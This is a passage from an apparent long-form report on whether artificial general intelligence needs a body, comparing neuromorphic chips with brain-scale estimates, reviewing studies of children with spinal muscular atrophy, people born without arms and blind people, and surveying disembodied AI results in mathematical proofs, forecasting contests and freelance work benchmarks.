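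Processing speed is much less of a problem than memory. Olin-Ammentorp assumes that an average neuron fires 0.7 times a second, so 100 trillion to a quadrillion synapses handle between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁴ signals a second. A single Hala Point can process 3.8 × 10¹⁴, so by this crude count one machine already handles signals about as fast as a brain. But even if a brain has only 100 trillion synapses, one machine can store 0.03% of what they hold at 4.7 bits each, or about 0.13% at one bit each.

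Other estimates of the brain's computing power lead to a similar conclusion. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%. Steven Byrnes guessed that one gaming PC would probably be enough, which implies about 10¹⁴.

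| | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Brain, from Byrnes's gaming PC | about 10¹⁴ |
| Brain, counting signals at synapses | 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Hala Point, synaptic operations | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Brain, Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 10¹⁵ |
| One Nvidia H100 GPU | about 10¹⁵ |
| 100,000 such GPUs | about 10²⁰ |
| Brain, Carlsmith's cautious upper figure | 10²¹ |

Adding a stored weight when a pulse arrives is a simpler operation than multiplying two 16-bit numbers, but the gaps are large enough for the comparison to be meaningful. Even if each of the 100,000 or more GPUs that trained Astra were only as fast as an H100, a chip from 2022, the cluster would have about 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. At 80 gigabytes each, the GPUs would also have 8,000 terabytes of memory, compared with 59 to 590 for the brain. AI companies therefore very likely already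 have enough raw capacity for AGI without neuromorphic chips. Chirimuuta would object that all these estimates for the brain leave out most of its chemistry, and if she is right, they are far too low.

Even if a machine has room for as many connections as a brain, somebody still has to decide which neurons connect and how strongly, or find a rule by which the machine can learn this. Nobody has a wiring diagram of a whole human brain, and one would not fully describe how the brain changes with experience. So far, people who run large networks on neuromorphic chips have mostly taken connection strengths from training on GPUs, from an animal's wiring diagram or from an equation.

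### Language models

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, started with a small, 370-million-weight language model that earlier researchers had redesigned to avoid matrix multiplication. Each weight is either zero or a shared value, positive or negative, so the hardware can add and subtract instead of multiplying. The model also keeps a running summary of the text so far, whereas a transformer, the usual design, looks back at every earlier word. Both changes suit Loihi 2, which keeps data beside its processors and works best with simple arithmetic.

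The model is made of 24 similar blocks, and the researchers put one block on each of 24 chips. They compared its speed and energy use with those of GPUs that were handling one request at a time:

| Hardware | Model | Tokens written per second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Loihi 2 chips | 370 million weights, no matrix multiplication | 41.5 | 0.4 joules |
| Nvidia H100, a datacentre GPU | The same model | about 13 | about 10 joules |
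| Nvidia H100 | Transformer, 370 million weights | 21 to 23 | 5.5 to 8.2 joules |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU for devices | Transformer, 400 million weights | 13 to 15 | 0.7 to 1.2 joules |

Loihi 2 has the best result in every row, but the comparisons have limits. The Jetson ran different models, so some of the difference may come from the model design rather than the chip. The H100 ran the same model, but it is designed to handle many requests together, and most of it sits idle with only one. The H100 was also much better at reading long prompts, because it can process all the words in parallel. At 16,000 tokens, it read nearly 13 times as fast as the Loihi 2 system and used about a quarter of the energy. The 24 Loihi 2 chips also left out the layers that turn words into numbers and back. The researchers expected the output layer to need seven more chips.

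Abreu and colleagues found that the language model stayed about as accurate when they reduced its numerical precision to what Loihi 2 allows. In a simulation on a GPU, its average score on six multiple-choice tests was 39.8%, compared with 39.6% at the original precision. Guessing would score about 33% on these tests, a transformer of the same size scored 41.1%, and a somewhat larger one, Qwen2-500M, scored 51.1%. Abreu and colleagues therefore showed that a neuromorphic chip can run a modern kind of language model efficiently, but not that it can run one that performs well.

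DeBole and colleagues at IBM ran Granite 3.3, a general-purpose model with 8 billion weights, on 84 NorthPole cards. They stored the weights in 4 bits each and corrected the resulting errors by training for up to two weeks on eight H100 GPUs. The compressed model averaged 56.8 on 19 tests, compared with 56.4 for the original. The system served 28 users at once with 2.8 milliseconds between tokens. It drew 10 kilowatts, including the servers, or about one joule per token. The paper has no GPU measurements on the same job, so it doesn't show how much energy NorthPole saves.

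DeBole and colleagues calculate that a model with 120 billion weights would need 440 cards in two racks. In the same proportion, a model with a trillion weights would need about 3,700 cards in 13 racks and draw about 400 kilowatts. This is a rough projection, not a design, but a datacentre could easily supply that much power. A large language model could therefore probably run on chips that keep all their memory on board, but it would be the same model that GPUs had trained, with the same knowledge and gaps.

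Some developers have also built larger models that they call spiking. *SpikingBrain* (2025) introduced two, with 7 billion and 76 billion weights, trained on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. The next version, *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), converted an existing transformer, Qwen3-4B, into a model with 5 billion weights. Producing the text version and an image-reading version took fewer than 7,000 hours of GPU time in total. The text version keeps more than 95% of Qwen3-4B's performance on average across general benchmarks.

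The network's spikes encode numbers. The network calculates with ordinary whole numbers, and a chip that supports spikes can expand each one into a short sequence of pulses and gaps. The chip does nothing during the gaps, which make up about 64% of the slots, and performance falls by only 0.69%. From hardware simulations, Pan and colleagues estimate that this would cut power by nearly half and chip area by about 70% compared with 8-bit arithmetic. Zhejiang University reports that Darwin Monkey itself runs a brain-inspired version of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, that can reason and solve mathematical problems. Its announcement includes no accuracy, speed or energy figures for the model.

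### A fly's brain and a physics equation

A fruit fly's brain suits these chips better than a language model does, because it is a network of spiking neurons with irregular connections. Wang and colleagues at Sandia loaded the adult fly's connectome of about 140,000 neurons onto 12 Loihi 2 chips. They merged synapses that joined the same two neurons, which cut the number of connections from 50 million to 15 million. They gave every neuron the same simple rule, a version of leaky integrate-and-fire.

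To check the result, they stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar and compared the resulting activity with a simulation on a conventional computer, run in a program called Brian 2. A few hundred neurons responded in both cases, mostly at similar rates. The team traced the differences to two simplifications, which changed how the sugar signal entered the network and limited the strongest weights.

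Brian 2 took about 4.4 seconds to simulate one second of the fly's neural activity. The chips took 0.054 seconds, or 0.012 seconds with a coarser time step, which is about 350 times as fast as Brian 2. When the researchers made every neuron fire at random, the chips' advantage shrank to about three times at 40 pulses a second per neuron, because the neurons were silent far less often and the chips had less computation to skip.

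Brian 2 is a general research tool, so the speedup over the fastest possible conventional program would be less than 350 times. Simulating a fly connectome also doesn't require a neuromorphic chip. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes simulating a larger one, with 166,700 neurons, on a single field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. Wang and colleagues don't report their simulation's energy use.

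Twelve Loihi 2 chips nominally hold about 12 million neurons and more than a billion synapses, but the fly brain model uses only about 1% of either capacity. One fly neuron can have more than 10,000 inputs, and a list of them all would overflow a core's memory. Wang and colleagues let inputs of equal strength share an entry, which cut the longest list from 10,356 entries to 165, but the cores then ran out of space for outgoing connections. If a human brain filled chips no better than the fly brain does, its 100 trillion synapses would need about 21,000 Hala Points and over 50 megawatts, rather than the 780 Hala Points and 2 megawatts calculated from headline capacities. Those capacities are therefore a poor guide to the size of brain that fits, though better software and chips would narrow the gap.

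The other Sandia result uses no brain data. In *Solving sparse finite element problems on neuromorphic hardware* (2025), Bradley Theilman and Brad Aimone used Loihi 2 to run the finite element method, which engineers use to calculate, for example, how heat spreads through a metal part. The method divides the part into thousands of small pieces, and the temperature of each depends on its neighbours, which gives thousands of equations to solve together. They turned the equations into a spiking network whose connections come directly from the physics, so the network needs no training. It solved a standard test problem, the Poisson equation, with useful accuracy, and adding chips shortened the calculation almost in proportion.

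This suits the hardware well because each piece exchanges signals only with its neighbours. It is useful engineering, but we can learn little from it about general intelligence because people already knew exactly what the network had to calculate. Craig Vineyard, who leads the Hala Point work at Sandia National Laboratories, says in the lab's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* that his team is not looking for "global replacements of all traditional processing" and suggests that neuromorphic systems could take over subsidiary tasks from supercomputers.

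### Training, memory and traffic

Large spiking networks are hard to train because backpropagation adjusts each weight based on how a slight change in it would affect the error. Suppose a neuron's threshold is 1 and its potential has reached 0.9. A slightly larger weight raises the potential to 0.91, but the neuron still doesn't fire, so the error stays the same. This happens for most weights most of the time, so backpropagation can't determine whether to increase or decrease them.

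Researchers usually deal with this by treating the neuron's response as smooth, rather than all at once, when they calculate the corrections. This works well enough for many smaller networks. But a spiking neuron's potential also depends on earlier time steps, so a GPU has to process the steps in order and remember them, which is much slower than processing them in parallel. Pan and colleagues call conventional spiking neurons "poorly suited to large-scale training" for these reasons. Developers have therefore built larger spiking models partly by simplifying the neuron, for instance by dropping the hard reset after each pulse, which makes the models less like spiking networks.

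Loihi 2 and the chip described in *Darwin3* (2023) both support on-chip learning, which would eliminate the need for GPUs, but no local learning rule yet rivals backpropagation in deep networks.

Memory is the main reason large models need so many chips. To keep data beside the processor, designers generally use SRAM, which needs six transistors per bit and costs far more than DRAM. Olin-Ammentorp notes that SRAM cells have hardly shrunk in recent generations of chips, so newer factories can't fit much more SRAM on a chip. A full rack of 288 NorthPole cards has 64.5 gigabytes of memory, less than the 80 gigabytes attached to one H100.

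SpiNNaker 2 instead uses memory outside the chip. Each chip has 2 gigabytes of DRAM, according to *SpiNNaker2* (2024), so the 35,000 chips in Dresden have about 70 terabytes. That is just above Olin-Ammentorp's lower estimate for a human brain, and far more than Hala Point has. But fetching weights from DRAM brings back some of the data movement that neuromorphic designs are supposed to avoid. At present, engineers can't have much memory that is both cheap and close to the processors.

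Large networks also have to send signals between chips. Hala Point's cores can exchange 3.5 petabytes a second, but only 5 terabytes a second, 700 times less, can cross between chips. Abreu and colleagues found that their language model generated text 1.7 times slower on 24 linked chips than they had estimated from a single chip, and used nearly seven times as much energy per token (0.405 joules instead of 0.059). They attribute part of the slowdown to communication and expect to recover much of the lost efficiency. The slowdown levelled off after about five chips, because each block of the model sends just one list of numbers to the next.

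A brain can't be divided into a chain like that because its neurons connect in all directions, so each chip would have to exchange pulses with many others all the time. *DarwinWafer* (2025) describes an attempt to make this exchange more efficient by mounting 64 Darwin3 chips on one silicon wafer, so that signals don't have to cross circuit boards. The wafer holds 150 million neurons and 6.4 billion synapses and uses 100 watts. Its designers mapped a mouse brain onto half of it. That half has room for fewer than 50 synapses for each of the mouse's roughly 70 million neurons, each of which has thousands in reality. The connections on the chips had a correlation of 0.645 with the ones they were meant to reproduce, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the much smaller zebrafish brain, the correlation was 0.896.

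### Why a datacentre removes part of the advantage

Neuromorphic chips save the most energy when their input changes little. For example, a camera that reports only the pixels that change sends almost no data while it watches an empty room, so a spiking chip attached to it can stay nearly idle and still respond at once when somebody walks in. The larger savings Intel reports for Loihi 2, up to 100 times less energy than conventional processors, come mainly from small tasks like this on live audio, video and other signals.

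A datacentre is normally busy, and it can save energy in a way that a device in an empty room can't. To answer a request, a GPU has to bring the model's weights in from memory, which takes about the same energy however many people it is answering. It can therefore group requests into a batch and share the cost. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token roughly as:

energy per token = m + k / b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy needed to move the weights, and m is the extra energy for each request. If k is 10 joules and m is 0.1 joules, each token takes 10.1 joules with one request in the batch and 0.3 joules with 50.

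In Abreu and colleagues' table, the H100 used about 10 joules per token for one request, compared with 0.4 for Loihi 2. If requests processed in a batch could share nearly all of the H100's 10 joules, about 25 simultaneous requests would close the gap, and a popular service has many more than that. The H100 uses little energy per token when it reads long prompts, which suggests that the extra work per token is small. Batching has limits, because each user waits longer as the batch grows and every request needs some memory of its own.

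Batching also weakens the popular comparison between a brain at 20 watts and a GPU at several hundred. Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's power by the speed at which people talk and gets about 6 joules per word. The 12 language models he compares it with use less energy per word on ordinary datacentre GPUs. This is a rough measure because the brain does much more than talk, but it suggests that running a language model on GPUs is not especially wasteful. Training one is still wasteful compared with a person. He estimates that a human body uses about as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a model with 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

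Many of the ideas that make neuromorphic chips efficient also work on GPUs. These include the techniques that let SpikingBrain2.0 skip most of a long document. Pan and colleagues found that low-precision arithmetic on GPUs made the model begin answering long prompts about 2.5 times sooner, with an accuracy loss of only 0.24%.

Neuromorphic hardware keeps an advantage where a quick reply matters more than the total number of replies. A model that reasons at length has to finish each token before it can start the next, and an AI agent often has to see the result of one action before choosing another. Larger batches don't make these steps faster. NorthPole takes 2.8 milliseconds per token, which might let such a system finish a long chain of reasoning sooner and could make a real difference to a datacentre that controlled robots. For most mental work, slower hardware would take longer to reach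 the same answer.

Intel also hopes for language models that learn continuously from new data, so that developers no longer have to retrain them periodically. This matters more for AGI than saving electricity, because continual learning is part of the cognitive definition. But it is still a hope. The language model on Loihi 2 had fixed weights, NorthPole only runs models trained elsewhere, and the fly brain model fit onto 12 chips only because its connections never changed. Its inputs of equal strength shared an entry in memory, so none of them could learn without affecting the others.

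Neuromorphic computing may need an effective learning method more than it needs more chips. Kudithipudi and colleagues hope for a neuromorphic "AlexNet moment", named after the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. AlexNet needed only two GPUs, and they think the neuromorphic equivalent could also come from a small system. Building a machine with as many synapses as a brain would make sense once such a method exists, but scale alone would not produce one.

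## What people and animals with limited senses or movement show

No known method lets any chip learn as efficiently as a child. Children are also the only learners that everyone agrees reach human-level general intelligence, and some do so without sight or with almost no ability to move. The development of these children is the best available evidence on how much bodily interaction a growing mind needs.

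### The kittens in the carousel

Defenders of embodiment most often cite an experiment on kittens. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reared kittens in the dark and, for three hours a day, put them in pairs in a lighted carousel. One kitten walked, and its movement pulled the other around in a carrier, so both saw much the same scenes. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass-topped table with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, but those that had been carried showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

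Held proposed that each movement an animal makes changes what it sees in a predictable way, and that the animal learns to guide itself by matching the two. An animal that is carried sees the changes but has made no movement to match them with.

In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague tested whether the passenger kittens had failed only because they had become timid or learned to sit still. They let kittens walk while seeing with one eye and carried them while they saw with the other. The kittens then passed the tests with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the other, whereas a timid kitten would have failed with both. In a related experiment, passengers that were later allowed to walk learned to reach out a paw towards an approaching surface, but they needed more hours of practice than kittens that had always walked.

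Held found similar effects in human adults. People who looked through prisms that shifted their view sideways learned to correct for the shift when they moved their own hands, but not when an experimenter moved their hands for them. They also adapted by walking but not by riding in a wheelchair, even when they steered it themselves. Held concluded that the feedback has to come from the same kind of movement the person is relearning.

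Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. Several found that people adapted just as well when somebody else moved them, and some found that people adapted without moving at all. The kitten experiment was particularly hard to replicate. In 1988 Richard Walk and his colleagues suspected that the passengers had been paying less attention. They took kittens that could not walk around and gave some of them toy cars to watch, while others drove a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to judge depth, but kittens with similar exposure to light and nothing to hold their attention did not. This suggests that walking was not essential, but it doesn't show that purely passive viewing is enough, because the attentive kittens could still move their heads and choose where to look.

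Research on mice gives a clearer idea of what early movement does. In *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, researchers removed, only in the visual cortex, a receptor that helps connections between neurons change. In mice that lacked it from their first experience of seeing while moving, neurons responded more weakly when the view did not match the animal's movement. These mice were later worse at learning to steer by sight. Older mice no longer needed the receptor in the visual cortex to learn such skills.

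All these studies, including the kitten experiment that Paolo and colleagues treat as evidence that AI needs a body, measured how well an animal or person guides movement by sight. A datacentre has no limbs, so it does not need this skill. Researchers have to study people to find out whether reasoning and language also depend on movement.

### Children who can hardly move

Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells in the spinal cord that control the muscles. It is a better test of how lack of movement affects learning than cerebral palsy. Cerebral palsy results from damage to the developing brain, so it is hard to tell whether a child's learning difficulties come from the damage or from the lack of movement. In type 1 spinal muscular atrophy, weakness begins within six months of birth, and untreated children never sit up unaided.

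*Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children* (Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the records of 22 children with spinal muscular atrophy type 1, aged 3 to 11, at a clinic in Milan. All of them used a ventilator, and the most severely affected could hardly speak. Most intelligence tests require speaking or using the hands, so the clinic used Raven's matrices, in which a child picks the missing piece of a pattern from six options. The examiner pointed to each option, and the child signalled yes or no with any reliable movement, such as of an eyebrow or the eyes.

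The children's median IQ was 120, against a population average of 100. The ten most severely affected had the same median IQ as the other twelve, although their median score on a 64-point movement scale was 13, compared with 32 for the others. One five-year-old girl scored 6 for movement and had an IQ of 130, the highest the conversion table allows. Thirteen children also took a grammar test in which they matched spoken sentences to pictures, and their median result was exactly average for their age.

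The children in this study may have been more able than most children with the disease. The clinic had seen 74 patients with type 1, and the researchers excluded those who could not signal yes and no or who had epilepsy, oxygen shortage or incomplete records. Raven's matrices also test only one kind of reasoning. Still, it is hard to see how 22 children could do so well if reasoning required years of handling objects. Early language also seems to develop normally in most cases. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions*, a review of research on early vocabulary, describes an Italian study in which 81% of babies with type 1 had normal comprehension at eight months.

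A lack of movement ought to harm spatial thinking more than other abilities, and movement does seem to matter in typical babies. At eight and a half months, babies who can crawl are better at finding a hidden toy than those who can't, and nine-month-old crawlers are better at recognising a rotated object. Children with type 2 of the disease can sit but not crawl or walk, so researchers can study them to test whether spatial thinking depends on getting around. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) describes three experiments that compared such children, aged about two or three, with healthy children of the same age. None of the children with the disease had ever crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair.

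| Task | Children with type 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object under one of several cups after the tray turns 180° | 12 | Same as healthy children |
| Work out which of three places an object is in after it moves out of sight | 14 | Better than healthy children |
| Understand French words for spatial relations | 12 | Same as healthy children |
| Use those words, such as "in front of" and "behind" | The same 12 | Better than healthy children |

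Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière conclude that moving around helps spatial skills to develop but is neither necessary nor sufficient. They suggest that the children might make up for not moving around by watching their surroundings more closely and by using language to get adults to move things for them. A child who says "put it behind the box" and sees what happens has a closed loop of action and feedback, although someone else carries out the action. This is probably the nearest human parallel to a datacentre that can send messages but can't move. The parallel is far from exact, because children with type 2 can usually use their hands a little.

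Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière also warn that a brain developing under unusual conditions may take a different route from a typical one. A normal overall result can also hide specific differences. In the exploratory study *Neuromuscular Diseases Affect Number Representation and Processing*, Schmidt, Felisatti and colleagues (2021) reported that spinal muscular atrophy and Duchenne muscular dystrophy affect how people think about numbers.

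### People born without arms or hands

According to an influential theory, we understand other people's actions by covertly imitating their movements in our own motor system. If so, a person born without arms should find it hard to understand what other people do with theirs.

*Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reports eight experiments on people born with no arms or with severely shortened ones. In one experiment, five such people watched videos of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors. The researchers revealed each video gradually and counted how many frames each person needed to name the action. All five did as well as people with arms. Across the eight experiments, participants also predicted and remembered arm movements about as well as other people.

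People born without arms did less well when the picture was poor. In another test, the actor appeared only as moving dots, one for each main joint. Relative to people with arms, three of the five recognised fewer arm actions than leg actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza at first emphasised the two who had no such trouble. They moderated that conclusion in their 2023 paper, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, after finding that people born without arms were, as a group, significantly less accurate at recognising arm actions from dots, though not from clear images. They now think that vision is normally enough to recognise actions and that covert imitation helps when it is not, for example by holding an unfamiliar gesture in memory for a few seconds.

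Vannuscorps and Caramazza doubt that people born without limbs compensate with unusually good vision, because such people use the same brain network as everyone else to recognise actions and perform the tasks in much the same way. Even if they do compensate, people don't need to have held a pair of scissors to know what somebody is doing with them.

### Colour without sight

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a person born blind could never really understand colour. He thought such a person might learn that marigolds are yellow but suppose that "yellow" meant their texture.

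Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, and her colleagues have tested this idea. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Aheimer and colleagues asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people about the colours of everyday objects. The blind participants agreed with each other much less than the sighted participants did about the colours. In Bedny's studies, only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, while all the sighted ones did.

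The researchers also asked how likely two randomly chosen objects of the same kind were to be the same colour. Both groups judged that two bananas or two stop signs probably would be and that two cars probably would not. Their answers were also nearly the same for invented objects, which nobody could have heard described, so the blind participants must have been reasoning from general knowledge about why things have colours. Some blind participants said that polar bears are black because black absorbs heat. The reasoning is sensible, and polar bears do have black skin, but their fur is not black.

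In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny says that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts, such as the colour of a marigold. This is almost the opposite of Locke's conclusion.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups expected a fairy-tale book to have more colours than an instruction manual. Sighted participants tended to mention books they had seen, whereas blind participants tended to reason about the maker's purpose, such as catching a child's attention. A blind participant's answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of sighted people, compared with 0.72 for a sighted participant's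 answers.

Knowledge from the senses and knowledge from language seem to rely partly on different brain regions. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Yanchao Bi and her colleagues compared brain scans of sighted people and people blind from birth or early childhood. Some regions supported knowledge of colour only in the sighted group, but a region in the left temporal lobe did so in both. A later review, *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain*, proposes that everyone stores knowledge in two forms, one from the senses and one from language. Alfonso Caramazza, who worked on both Bi's study and the research on people without arms, told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that blind people learn about red the way sighted people learn about quarks or justice.

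Blind people's knowledge does have gaps, though. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* points out that in one of Bedny's studies only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows, and that in another group's study blind people did not use colour when they sorted fruit and vegetables. These findings fit Harnad's account of grounding fairly well, since blind people can connect many of their words to the world through touch and hearing. They don't show what would happen to a learner that had connected none of its words to the world.

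### Helen Keller

The American writer Helen Keller, born in 1880, lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months old. From the age of six she learned language from her teacher, Anne Sullivan, who spelled words into her hand. Keller earned a degree from Radcliffe College in 1904 and wrote several books.

Keller had more contact with the world than people suggest when they sometimes cite her as proof that a mind can flourish with hardly any. Chalmers points out that she had touch, smell, taste and her bodily senses, and that she was not born deaf or blind. She could see and hear for her first year and a half, which included the months when most children begin to understand words. She could also walk, explore and handle objects freely, which children with spinal muscular atrophy cannot do. Her life shows that a person can become highly educated through touch alone if someone works hard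 to teach them.

### What all of them still had

| | Missing | Still available |
|---|---|---|
| Children with spinal muscular atrophy type 1 | Most voluntary movement | Sight, hearing, touch, a way to signal |
| People born without arms | Arms and hands | All the senses, legs and feet |
| People blind from birth | Sight | Hearing, touch, smell, free movement |
| Helen Keller after her illness | Sight and hearing | Touch, smell, taste, free movement |

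There is good evidence against the strongest version of the embodiment claim. Normal general intelligence does not require sight, hands or the ability to walk. Anyone who argues that a machine must have human-like hands and legs before it can think has to explain why people can think without them.

These cases do not show that a mind could do without all the senses and movement at once. Each person in the table had lost only one or two channels and could rely on the rest. Chalmers concedes in his discussion of pure thinkers that there is no known case of a person born without any senses who learned to think. Everyone in the table also had parents or teachers who talked to them, noticed what they were trying to do and responded. For the children who can hardly move, this help may have replaced much of what other children get from using their hands.

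### The inheritance from evolution

These people inherited brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years in which animals moved, grasped and chased each other. A defender of embodiment can argue that a child who never moves doesn't show that intelligence can arise without a body, because the child may be born with much of what that experience taught.

Most people have an area of the visual system that responds to both hands and tools. Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2017) found the same area in people born without hands (*Sensorimotor-independent development of hands and tools selectivity in the visual cortex*), and other researchers have found it in people born blind. By contrast, the area that responds to letters appears only in people who have learned to read. The most likely explanation is that our ancestors used their hands for millions of years, long enough for evolution to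 shape the brain for it, whereas writing is only about 5,000 years old.

Evolution can have passed on only a limited amount of information in this way. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds less than a gigabyte, and only part of it concerns the brain. LeCun estimates that a large language model is trained on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, more than 100,000 times as much. The genome is too small to hold a detailed record of what our ancestors saw and touched. It more likely holds something compact, such as a rough wiring plan, rules for learning and a few drives, like a baby's interest in faces.

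This makes it hard to draw conclusions about machines in either direction. A network that starts from random weights has none of this inheritance, so it might need far more contact with the world than a child does, in which case we can learn little from the children in Milan about what a datacentre could do. But if the inheritance is compact, it may be the kind of starting structure that Minai thinks language models lack, and engineers could build it in once they knew what it was. A neuromorphic copy of an animal's connectome would already include some of it, since the wiring reflects what the animal inherited and what it learned.

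The likely fate of a baby without any senses is just as hard to interpret. A growing brain needs outside signals to develop properly, but a computer doesn't grow, and its developers can set its connections directly.

The colour studies call for similar caution in comparing blind people with language models trained only on text, which also know a good deal about colour. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott rejects the comparison in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*. He takes the studies to show only that people can understand language about visible things without having seen them. Kim and colleagues argue that blind people use what they hear to build theories about causes, and they think text-trained algorithms do not. A blind person and a language model might then give the same answer about a banana for different reasons, and the difference would show up only when somebody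 asked about something neither had encountered before.

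## What AI systems without bodies can and cannot do

A language model that only repeats what people have written should fail on questions that nobody has answered yet, such as unsolved mathematical problems and questions about future events. Language models have now been tested on both. They run on conventional chips and have no human-like body, so they are the nearest existing test of what a neuromorphic datacentre could do without one.

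AI systems without bodies have some contact with the world. Developers train the leading models on text and images, and some models on video too. Once in use, the models also act through software tools and messages to people, and receive the results as new input. But they have no sense of touch, effort or balance, and nothing like an animal's continuous coupling of sensing and movement.

### Mathematics

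On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a simple version of it in a blog post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, we would expect about 78,627 primes below a million. There are actually 78,498, about 130 fewer. According to the hypothesis, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which is 1,000 for a million.

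The proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

On 23 November Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with the rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2 and the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The definitions differ only in some plus and minus signs. For a 20 × 20 grid, each definition requires adding about 2.4 quintillion products, but the determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps. The proofs show that no method built from additions and multiplications gives the permanent a comparable shortcut. Aaronson (2026) explains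 in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

These results are hard to explain as repetition. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Like AI's earlier success on the bar exam, the results also count against Moravec's claim that abstract thought rests on older sensorimotor skills.

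Claude did not work alone. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger thezvi quotes Alpöge's account of how they divided the work. Alpöge chose the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simplified version of the problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him, for instance by working out how long a chain of transformations the argument needed. A system that writes Lean also works in a closed loop, because the Lean checker rejects any step that does not follow. So the proofs fit Ma and Narayanan's view that a digital environment can supply the feedback an intelligent agent needs.

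Mathematics is also where a missing body should matter least. Turing included it in his list of fields for a bodiless machine, and Chalmers starts his case for thought without senses with arithmetic. He is wary of extending the case to all of mathematics, because geometry may depend on spatial thinking. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, and that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding.

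### Forecasting

Forecasting is a better test of whether models understand ordinary human affairs. Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means that the two teams did equally well:

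| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is so small that two equally good teams would show one at least as large about 94% of the time. The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

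A forecaster who works with one of the AI companies in forecasting contests used to think that lived experience would keep people ahead of AI. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that language models lack the tacit knowledge of how things tend to go that people acquire "from actually living". He now thinks this matters less than he once did, because human forecasters often use judgement as a shortcut when a full analysis would take too long, and a model can do the full analysis. In half an hour it can do research that would take him a week. For one question, the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

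For this kind of question, more reading can apparently make up for a lack of lived experience. But contests like these favour reading, because organisers need questions about events whose outcomes will be published, and people have usually written a good deal about those events beforehand. The results are weaker evidence about situations that leave no written trace, such as whether a particular colleague is about to resign.

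### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents messier tasks, drawn from real freelance projects, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, roughly twice the score of GPT-6 Astra. Agents still fall short on most projects, and the index includes only work that a freelancer can deliver over the internet.

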